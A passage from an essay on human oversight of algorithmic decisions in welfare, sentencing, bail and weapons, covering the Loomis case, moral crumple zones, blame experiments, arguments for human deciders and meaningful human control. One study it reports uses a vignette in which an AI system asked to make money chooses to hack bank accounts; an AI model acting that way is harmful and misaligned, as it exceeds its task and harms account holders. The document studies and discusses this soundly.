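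If the caseworker rejects correct advice to suspend a payment, public money goes to someone who isn't entitled to it, and her manager will want to know why. She can reasonably answer that the bank statement seemed to explain the income, even though the explanation turned out to be false. An office that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud has to expect some mistakes like this.

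If an official rejects an algorithm's bad advice, the claimant keeps the money and may never learn how close they came to losing it. The official might have read the file carefully, or she might just have liked the claimant's name. She owes her reasons either way, but nobody is likely to ask for them, because who asks depends largely on the outcome. The quality of her decision depends on what she knew and did at the time.

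Some people would go further and say that an officer who defers hands over her responsibility along with the judgement, just as a patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribed is not to blame if the doctor chose the wrong drug. But a fraud model can't take the blame as a doctor can. Responsibility would have to pass to the people who built or bought the model, and they can reply that it only gave advice. Chiodo and colleagues warn of this two-way deferral, in which staff rely on the machine while its designers rely on the staff for safety.

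A better view is that deferring changes what the officer has to justify. She has to show why she trusted the system about this claim, rather than why she thinks the claimant is hiding income. That means showing that the system has a good record on similar claims, that it had the correct facts, and that nothing in the file pointed the other way. This explains why ignoring the letter is worse than failing to notice a flaw deep inside the model. But an officer with ten minutes per file and no access to the error rates can't give those reasons, so the manager who told her to trust the system has to give them instead. Even good reasons may not satisfy the claimant, because the system's record is mostly about other people's claims.

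### Considering a score without relying on it

Eric Loomis made a similar complaint in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending on three scales, and he scored high on all three. The trial judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when he ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement, followed by supervision.

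Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. The company kept its weighting of the factors secret, so he could not test it, and the scores compared him with a group instead of judging him as an individual. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. It still upheld the sentence. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the decisive factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence.

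In separate opinions in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and Justice Abrahamson wrote that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The court thus left responsibility with the judge, who must justify the sentence on grounds that would stand without the score.

The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS and had used it only to corroborate his findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court counted this in his favour, but then why should a judge see a score that may not change anything? Corroboration has some value. In the officer's example, the system's agreement raises the chance that she is right from 80% to 97%. But by the same reasoning, a judge should be less confident when the system disagrees with him, and sometimes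 that should change the sentence.

The court partly allows for this, because it lets judges use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. That is hard to reconcile with its ban on using scores to determine who goes to prison, unless the ban is mainly meant to protect defendants from high scores. The court's approach would then resemble the rule of suspending a payment only if the officer and the system agree. A welfare officer would need her own grounds to stop a payment, but could decide not to stop it because of a low score. Per 1,000 claims in the example above, the office would miss 36 more frauds than if it always followed the system, and would wrongly suspend 64 fewer people.

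The approach also depends on decision-makers knowing what influenced them. A judge who has seen a high score can't easily tell how severe he would have been without it. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the court's instructions. An officer could reduce the problem by recording her own view before she looks at the score. That record would be much stronger evidence than a later statement that the score made no difference.

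### The nearest human

Requiring an officer to give her own reasons also makes her easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

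One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. At one point one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's input. When the nose rose too far, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

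French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that certification also encourages blaming the pilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

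The pilots made fatal errors, and Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover, but she questions how much of the blame they deserved. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

Her cases don't establish how often this happens, and she includes one where it didn't. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses while the display showed no dose. A *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Wrongful suspensions usually come to light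 slowly, as Robodebt's false debts did, so press coverage may be less of a danger to welfare officers than to pilots. Inside the office, though, the first complaint will probably go to the officer who signed the suspension.

An agency can also benefit from having a human reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Ben Green's warning that human-oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. The agency can blame a reviewer who signed without time to read the file, even though that signature gave the claimant little protection.

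### Whom observers blame

Elish's evidence comes mainly from accident reports and press coverage. Experiments can test more directly whether observers blame people for following a machine or for ignoring it.

Doctors face this question in malpractice cases. Legal scholars had argued that doctors would increase their liability by following an AI system's advice to depart from standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who used AI advice. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, who each read one of four scenarios online. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants assessed the doctor's liability.

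*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that, contrary to the scholars' worry, lay jurors in American experiments were more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors rejected AI advice. Real jurors also hear witnesses and deliberate, which could change their minds. In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead, and they may be more willing than lay people to accept a doctor's reasons for rejecting AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues designed a randomised trial to examine that difference.

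If real jurors behave the same way, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow advice she doubts. Juries also see a biased sample of her decisions, because a patient whose doctor rightly ignored bad advice has nothing to sue over. A welfare office could create the same incentive by investigating officers' mistakes only when they had overridden the algorithm. Officers would soon stop overriding it, and the office would lose the disagreements that made their review useful.

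The medical experiments asked about the doctor's liability, not the machine's. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to rate both. In their first study, 50 participants read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, a harmless goal. The system chooses to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the blame due to each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. Later studies, with about 160 participants each, changed who chose the goal and the means, and then swapped the roles:

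| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 45 | 78 |
| Person orders hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |
| AI orders hacking, person carries it out | 87 | 57 |

When only the person or only the AI system chose the crime, participants mostly blamed whichever one had chosen it. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free than a human to refuse an instruction.

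The closest story to that of an officer who follows advice is the one in which a person carries out the AI's order, where following a machine was clearly a poor excuse. But anyone who hacks a bank knows it is a crime, whereas an officer who suspends a payment because of a bad score is doing something that looks lawful and routine. None of these stories tests how people would judge her.

The high ratings for the AI are a different problem, because an AI system can't compensate the people whose accounts it emptied. The ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When Carro and Lagnado split it into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, the user's blame rating fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had still only asked for money. Adding the system's developer to the story also made participants see the user as less of a cause, but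 barely changed how they saw the AI. An incident report that lists every component and supplier might therefore make the official who switched the system on look less responsible than a shorter report would.

### One click or thirty exchanges

A caseworker's single click is easier to trace than thirty exchanges with the system, but the exchanges leave a fuller record of what went into the decision. Chiodo and colleagues therefore see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Even a complete log may not settle who was responsible, because the caseworker's answers change the system's next questions, which in turn change how the caseworker sees the claim. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure the effect in a working office.

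The argument is plausible, but an office could learn more from a log than the argument assumes. Suppose the caseworker entered "partner" when the second adult in the home was a lodger. The office could correct that answer and rerun the claim with her other answers unchanged. If the system no longer recommended suspension, her mistake led to the recommendation. This test would settle many simple cases. It would not always work, because the corrected answer might lead to questions she never saw, and a rerun cannot show how she would have reasoned.

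The trade-off also looks worse than it is because a single click makes responsibility seem clearer than it is. Anyone can see who clicked, just as anyone could see which pilot pulled the nose up. This makes it easy to blame them without establishing how much control they had. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and warn courts against making the human a scapegoat.

The difficulty they describe mainly concerns blame. A log of thirty exchanges makes it easier to explain a suspension to the claimant, even if nobody can work out each contributor's share of the fault. Courts can also award compensation without knowing those shares. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Because a single fibre can cause the disease, nobody could prove which employer was to blame. The courts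 held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk, and in 2006 the House of Lords divided the damages according to each employer's contribution to that risk, which courts sometimes measured by the length of exposure. The Compensation Act 2006 then allowed a worker to recover the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others.

Dividing the damages would work badly for a suspended benefit. Courts can divide asbestos damages by years of exposure, but there is no obvious way to divide a wrongful suspension between thirty answers, a threshold and training data. The claimant would also have to pursue every contributor separately. The rule in the Compensation Act suits her much better, because the welfare office would have to repay her in full before it argued with its software supplier about who should bear the cost.

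## Arguments that some decisions must be made by a human

Many people would object to a machine that sentenced defendants, took children from their parents, dismissed workers, stopped benefits or killed soldiers, even if it never made a mistake. A responsibility gap can't explain this objection, because nobody needs to take the blame for a correct decision.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a well-known argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that humans must make some decisions themselves. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought computers might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but on grounds that no human being should accept, so people ought not to give them the task of judging.

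He distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so a program can do it once it has an aim and the facts. Choosing takes judgement, and it includes settling what to aim at. In the welfare office, working out that a score of 0.93 exceeds a threshold of 0.9 is deciding, while agreeing that one wrongful suspension is as bad as nine missed frauds is choosing. But the office could choose once and let the program decide forty thousand times, so the distinction alone doesn't show that a person must review each file. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four reasons why somebody must choose afresh for each claimant.

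### Judging a person and not a type

The most familiar reason concerns statistics:

1. Officials who do something serious to a person owe her a judgement of her own case on its merits.
2. A model judges her by what happened with people who resemble her.
3. Only a human can judge a case on its own merits.
4. So a human should make such decisions.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only humans can provide individual justice, which in its pure form means assessing each case without comparing it to earlier ones or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a conflict in the courts between this focus on the individual and predictive algorithms. Law has traditionally tried to understand the individual through careful evaluation, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from facts about populations.

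Suppose the model gives a claimant a score of 0.93 because her account received three deposits of £400 in May. The money came from cousins helping to pay for her brother's funeral. The model has no input for funerals, so it would give the same score to anyone with those deposits. A caseworker who reads the claimant's letter can see that the funeral matters without having been told to look for one.

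But human decision-makers also generalise, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). The caseworker believes the letter because most letters like it have been true, and trusts the undertaker's invoice because most invoices are genuine. Without generalisations, she would have no basis for her decision.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The claimant needs a decision-maker who can consider facts that nobody listed in advance, and a model with a fixed set of inputs can't. But the human advantage is shrinking, because a language model can also read the letter. Openness to such facts can also make decisions inconsistent, since two caseworkers may treat the same letter differently. Binns accepts that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that an office may spread its human attention unevenly, so that only some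 people get individual justice.

Other writers base the same conclusion on dignity. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality, and should therefore not have power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may take a life without due process, which requires a human to consider the particular killing. They believe a more accurate weapon would not solve the problem, because the target deserves a decision made by someone who knows what death is.

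Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), extends this argument to courts and hospitals. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from somebody who understands what it will do to his life, endorses it and tells him. So does a patient whose insurer won't pay for life-saving treatment. A judge who reads out a sentence that a program computed has not done this, even if every expert would have imposed the same sentence. Susienka also thinks that people who stop making hard moral judgements, including judges, gradually lose the ability to make them.

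One of her supporting claims, that a probability reveals nothing about an individual case, goes too far. If 93 of every 100 claimants with a certain score are hiding income, the office has a good reason to look at the next claimant with that score, even though it doesn't know whether that person is one of the seven who aren't.

A more serious difficulty is that human deciders often show no recognition either. A caseworker who approves four hundred suspensions a day does not recognise the people affected, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. Some defendants would even prefer a machine. Someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly may not want to face another human judge. Susienka concedes this and would not stop people from choosing an AI judge.

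Her best reply is that a human who fails to recognise someone could have done better. The office can give its caseworkers fewer files, but no change in staffing will make a program understand what an eviction is like. This is persuasive for a life sentence or the removal of a child, where the people affected will remember for decades who told them and how, but much less so for a benefit cut of £5 a week. And if humans make more mistakes than the program, a sympathetic conversation doesn't make up for an honest claimant losing her flat.

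### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) think that something can be wrong with what a soldier does even if he fights for a just cause, obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets. Their example is a man who hates the people of a neighbouring country, longs to kill them, and eagerly enlists when their army invades. They compare him with a sociopathic soldier, whom moral reasons don't move at all, and argue that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

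One argument is that some grave acts, above all killing, are fully right only if the person who does them acts for the reasons that make them right. To act for a reason, one must be able to treat a consideration as counting in favour of the act, which requires believing it or at least being aware of it. On this view, machines have neither beliefs nor awareness, so even a weapon that always picks the right target never kills for the right reason, and a state has a moral reason not to use it.

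Purves and colleagues also argue that nobody could reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to follow. That objection is less convincing now, because a model trained on examples doesn't need such a list. The argument about reasons doesn't depend on that objection, because it is meant to apply even to a weapon that chooses correctly every time.

Most people care whether a police officer on duty makes a lawful arrest out of duty or out of spite. This counts against the reply, which some people would make, that soldiers' private motives don't matter because they act for the state. Purves and colleagues accept that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they see a difference between knowing that a few will get in and deliberately sending an army of them.

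Landmines are a harder problem for this argument, because a landmine has no reasons at all and people usually judge the soldier who laid it. Purves and colleagues answer that an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill, while an autonomous one would. This awkwardly implies that a mine that could tell a soldier from a child would be morally worse, in one respect, than a mine that blew up both. They accept this and say that the more discriminating mine could still be better overall. Their argument therefore gives a reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons can outweigh, not a case for a complete ban.

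It may not take much to outweigh the concern about a weapon's motives. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army study from the Iraq War and says the number of war crimes that American troops admitted to or saw was staggering. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses that study to argue that a robot only has to behave better than the average soldier. Nobody has shown that a weapon can do this in a real war. But if one could, civilians who survived because it didn't panic would have little reason to object to its motives.

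The argument is weaker still in a welfare office. A caseworker may stop a fraudulent payment because she enjoys stopping payments, which reflects badly on her but doesn't entitle the claimant to the money. Motives matter more in sentencing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment, unlike a parking fine, expresses condemnation. A program can calculate a ten-year sentence without condemning anybody. One could answer that the condemnation comes from the law and the judge only delivers it, but that answer works better for fixed sentences than for crimes where the judge decides how bad the conduct was.

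### A judge who could be a defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, want a defence of human judgement that will outlast any advantage humans now have in accuracy. They begin with democracy:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine can't go to prison, lose a child or miss the rent.
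3. So a machine should not judge people in these matters, however well it would do so.

Their model is the criminal jury. Each juror could one day be the defendant, and because jurors know this, the verdict is a judgment among equal citizens. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They admit that juries weren't created so that equals would judge one another, but consider this one of the best reasons to keep them.

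The argument doesn't apply to every role in a courtroom. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson (2019) suggests that the prosecutor may need to be human, because courts can hardly review a decision to drop a case, but that a machine could take over the defence lawyer's job entirely. This distinction is sensible, since a defence lawyer works for the defendant and has no power to punish him.

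Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that reversible roles are a means to other ends. With human judges the two go together, but AI judges might achieve those ends without reversible roles. For example, one end might be to keep punishments humane. A human judge who might be punished has a reason to care about prison conditions. A program has no such reason, but the voters and legislators who write its sentencing rules could still end up in prison under them. If that is enough to keep sentences humane, the judge doesn't also have to be at risk of punishment.

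Reversibility is also often only formal. A well-paid judge could in theory claim housing benefit and lose it, but he doesn't worry about that, whereas a caseworker on a low wage might. The argument implies that a firm's owner is a worse person to decide on a dismissal than a manager, because the manager could lose her own job over a poor appraisal and the owner could not. This is plausible, but it limits which people should decide as well as whether a machine may.

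Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later argued, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that the judge's own vulnerability matters because it makes mercy easier. They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Mercy means considering what has happened to a person and sparing her even though the rules condemn her. If a welfare office programmed its system to cancel every debt under £50, that would be lenient, but it would not be mercy, because the rules would entitle a claimant who owed £49 to the cancellation.

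People who defend human judges for their mercy may be right that no rule can show it, but they have to accept some favouritism, which is hardest to detect in merciful decisions. A judge who spares a young man because he reminds him of his son is being merciful, but the next defendant goes to prison because he lacks that resemblance.

Susienka argues that people should also stay involved because judges who apply a law to actual people keep having to ask whether it is a good law, and because a jury can refuse to convict. Robodebt is some evidence for this, since the tribunal member who ruled against averaging had real cases in front of him. But the department kept using averaging after his ruling, which shows how easily an institution can ignore such a person.

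### Justifying power over other people

An employer who can dismiss a worker, or an office that can stop her rent money, has power over her. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that such power is legitimate only if members of the community can tell that its holders have the authority to use it and are using it properly. For that, the holders must be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. On his account, an institution that can't explain its model can't legitimately use it to exercise power.

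In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations of decisions that affect them so that they can practise what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means looking after their own interests when dealing with an institution. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker because her "performance score" fell. She doesn't know whether it fell because she was slow, because she was ill or because a scanner was broken, so she can't challenge the dismissal or do better in her next job.

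Lazar's version can expose problems that hers might miss. If a welfare system has learned to suspend people who give up easily, a full explanation to one claimant may reveal nothing odd about that person's case. Somebody has to compare thousands of cases to see the pattern, and that requires an explanation to the public.

One objection is that the need for explanations counts against opaque systems, not against automated systems in general. A program that adds up points for missing documents can print every step of its calculation, whereas judges often can't say what led them to a decision, as the dispute over Loomis's risk scores showed. Someone who cares about explanations might therefore prefer the program.

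But justifying a decision takes more than explaining it. Someone has to listen to objections and change the decision if the objections are good. Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to explain, but nobody could justify using it. A program can display the threshold of 0.9, but it takes an official to defend treating nine missed frauds as equal to one wrongful suspension. She can do this without knowing any particular claimant. This argument suits a welfare office best, partly because it doesn't require caseworkers to be more sensitive than they are.

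### When people decide worse

Requiring a human to decide harms the people affected if humans decide worse than machines. The evidence economists and lawyers usually cite is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decided whether defendants waited for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't come back to court. Using arrests between 2008 and 2013, the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from each defendant's age, charges and criminal record, but not race.

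Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this problem by using differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The lenient judge's records show which of the 90 came back to court. If the model picks the ten riskiest of those 90 for jail, 80 remain free, as with the strict judge. Everyone in both groups of 80 was actually released, so the researchers can count how many in each group failed to appear.

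In a simulation of the whole city, the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. It could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. The judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and over half of those they released failed to appear.

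The researchers also trained a second model only to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves. This is strong evidence that the judges were inconsistent, because the model copied their usual practice but left out whatever made a judge harsher or softer on a particular day.

Later research supports some of these findings and weakens others. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) compared release rates for white and Black defendants, again in New York. They found that differences in risk explained only about a third of the gap, and attributed the rest to the judges' decisions. This strengthens the case against relying on human judgement.

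*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) examined whether the New York judges were really predicting badly. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or he may have judged it correctly and had another reason for the release, such as a belief that jail does more harm to the very young. After allowing for such preferences, Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and the true share may be much higher. For the remaining judges, the records alone couldn't rule out that they predicted well but had different values.

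The gains also came from a simulation in which the model replaced the judge. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a different, simpler risk score, but left the decision to them. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that this produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Bail is also unusually easy to predict by machine, because a defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions rely too much on what people can count, and that this changes the decision itself. For example, a child protection agency can count the children who return to hospital within a year more easily than those who are afraid to go home. If it trains a model on hospital visits, the model will predict those visits well, and the agency may start to treat them as the definition of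 harm.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on who holds power. He finds that none supports a general right. He cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to public pressure and dropped a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

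Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. To be well calibrated in his sense, a system must respect due process, privacy and equality as well as produce accurate probabilities. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes much further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it.

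Huq's proposal is attractive for a wrongly suspended claimant, since a better model would have kept her in her flat and a right to be heard by a human might not have. But he would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, as in many jobs that lack a good measure of performance, or where a decision involves a morally charged judgement. Susienka cites him as a supporter of a right to a human decision, which he isn't, though his exception for moral judgements brings him closer to Susienka's view than his title suggests.

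The size of that exception matters. Huq thinks machines are suited to welfare decisions and to the predictive parts of bail and sentencing. Yet suspending a payment at p = 0.93 combines a prediction with a moral judgement about which mistakes are worse. He would probably say that people can make the moral judgement beforehand, because he thinks human and machine decisions differ more in when people are involved than in whether they are. Each of the four arguments for human deciders therefore needs a reason why involvement beforehand is too early.

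### Every case, an appeal or only the rules

The argument about right reasons requires the most human involvement. If a killing is right only when someone does it for the right reasons, a human must act on those reasons in every case, because neither a good rule nor a later inquiry can supply them. This requirement covers only acts as grave as killing and perhaps punishment, and it can be outweighed by the benefits of using a machine.

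Susienka's version of the dignity argument also requires a human to make each high-stakes decision. She doubts that letting people override a machine is enough, because reviewers will be under pressure to agree with it. But her argument doesn't require a human to make favourable decisions, because nobody has to bear the moral weight of continuing to pay someone's benefit. A welfare office could let its system approve payments automatically and require a caseworker to make every decision to suspend one, which would cost far less than having people decide everything. Susienka leaves it to public debate to settle exactly which decisions need a human, and suggests that they will probably include those about liberty, health and relationships.

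A decision process might need only a right of appeal to take account of individual facts, as long as the claimant can appeal before she loses anything. Huq retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. A right of appeal would make correcting such errors less dependent on luck, and some legal systems already guarantee human review. Appeals work badly for decisions to remove a child from a family, because a successful appeal can't restore the months they spent apart.

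In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that appeals can increase the number of errors. If the wealthy parents of students who deserved low grades are the ones who complain, fallible reviewers will raise some correct grades.

The same could happen in the welfare office. The system from the earlier example judges 90% of claims correctly. Out of 1,000 claimants, it suspends 180 who are fraudulent and 80 who are honest, and it misses 20 frauds. Suppose half of the suspended fraudulent claimants appeal, but only a quarter of the honest ones do, because the others are ill or frightened or have given up. The reviewer decides 80% of appeals correctly.

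| | Honest claimants suspended | Frauds paid | Total errors | Total harm, with a wrongful suspension counted as nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 80 | 20 | 100 | 740 |
| With appeals | 64 | 38 | 102 | 614 |

Appeals slightly increase the number of errors, as Huq fears, but they reduce the harm by about a sixth because the errors they correct are worse than those they add. The larger problem is that 60 honest claimants never appeal. An office that relied on appeals would give individual consideration to the people best able to demand it. The office would do better to phone everyone it was about to suspend.

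How much human involvement role-reversibility requires depends on why it matters. If a verdict has to come from an equal, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson first argued, a person must give every verdict. If the point is mercy, it might be enough for a person to hear pleas for mercy after the verdict, as a governor can pardon someone whom a court has correctly sentenced. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about the ends role-reversibility serves, human-made rules could be enough, provided that the people who make them must also live under them.

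The argument about legitimate power requires the least human involvement in individual cases. Officials have to set the rules, defend them in public and change them when someone shows that they are unfair. Vredenburgh's claimant also needs an explanation she can use and somewhere to take her objection, so a person must hear her appeal. But no caseworker has to review her file before the system acts, unless asking people first is the only way to find out how the rules affect them.

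## What counts as meaningful human control

A person can take part in every decision without deciding anything. The caseworker who approves four hundred suspensions a day can block any of them, but if she would click "approve" whatever the file contained, she protects claimants no more than a fully automatic system would. Baum and Laux deny that such rubber-stamping is meaningful oversight. They think a supervisor on the loop with the training and means to step in may protect people better.

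The caseworker lacks what is usually called *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit a British campaign group, Article 36, with putting it at the centre of that debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over each attack. Armed forces often require only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) reports the criticism that this requirement is too loose, because the operator may have little time, see only part of the situation and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

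*Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out that many governments liked the new phrase "meaningful human control" but didn't agree on what it meant. This left engineers unsure what to build and lawyers unsure what to require.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a definition that many later writers use. The definition comes from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street and know that he should help, but still be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour comes from his own mind but doesn't respond to his reasons. A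 brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapts the two requirements to it.

The first condition is *tracking*, which means that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether its decision would change if those reasons or facts called for a different one. Suppose three deposits in a benefit claimant's account are gifts towards a funeral. A system that tracks the welfare office's reasons would keep paying her, but would stop if the deposits were undeclared wages.

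Good results alone don't prove tracking. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very accurately, but it was only detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a fraud model could be right 90% of the time partly because it flags people who move house often, if they happened to commit more fraud in the years it learned from. It could then wrongly flag honest people because they moved often.

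The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intends harm. A welfare office would have the same gap if its analysts knew that the model did badly with self-employed claimants but the manager who approved it didn't know this.

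Tracing is meant to identify who should answer for harm and also to prevent it, because someone who understands the danger and expects to answer for any harm has a reason to act early.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what she wants and she knows what it will do. They are right that being in control differs from acting well. But the example makes it hard to say which reasons are "relevant". A welfare manager who cares only about saving money, and knowingly uses a system that wears claimants down until they give up, would seem to have meaningful control too.

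### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who does the checking. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
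- *Epistemic access*: she understands enough about the situation to know what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone it affects. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could use his power to mark down applicants of colour.

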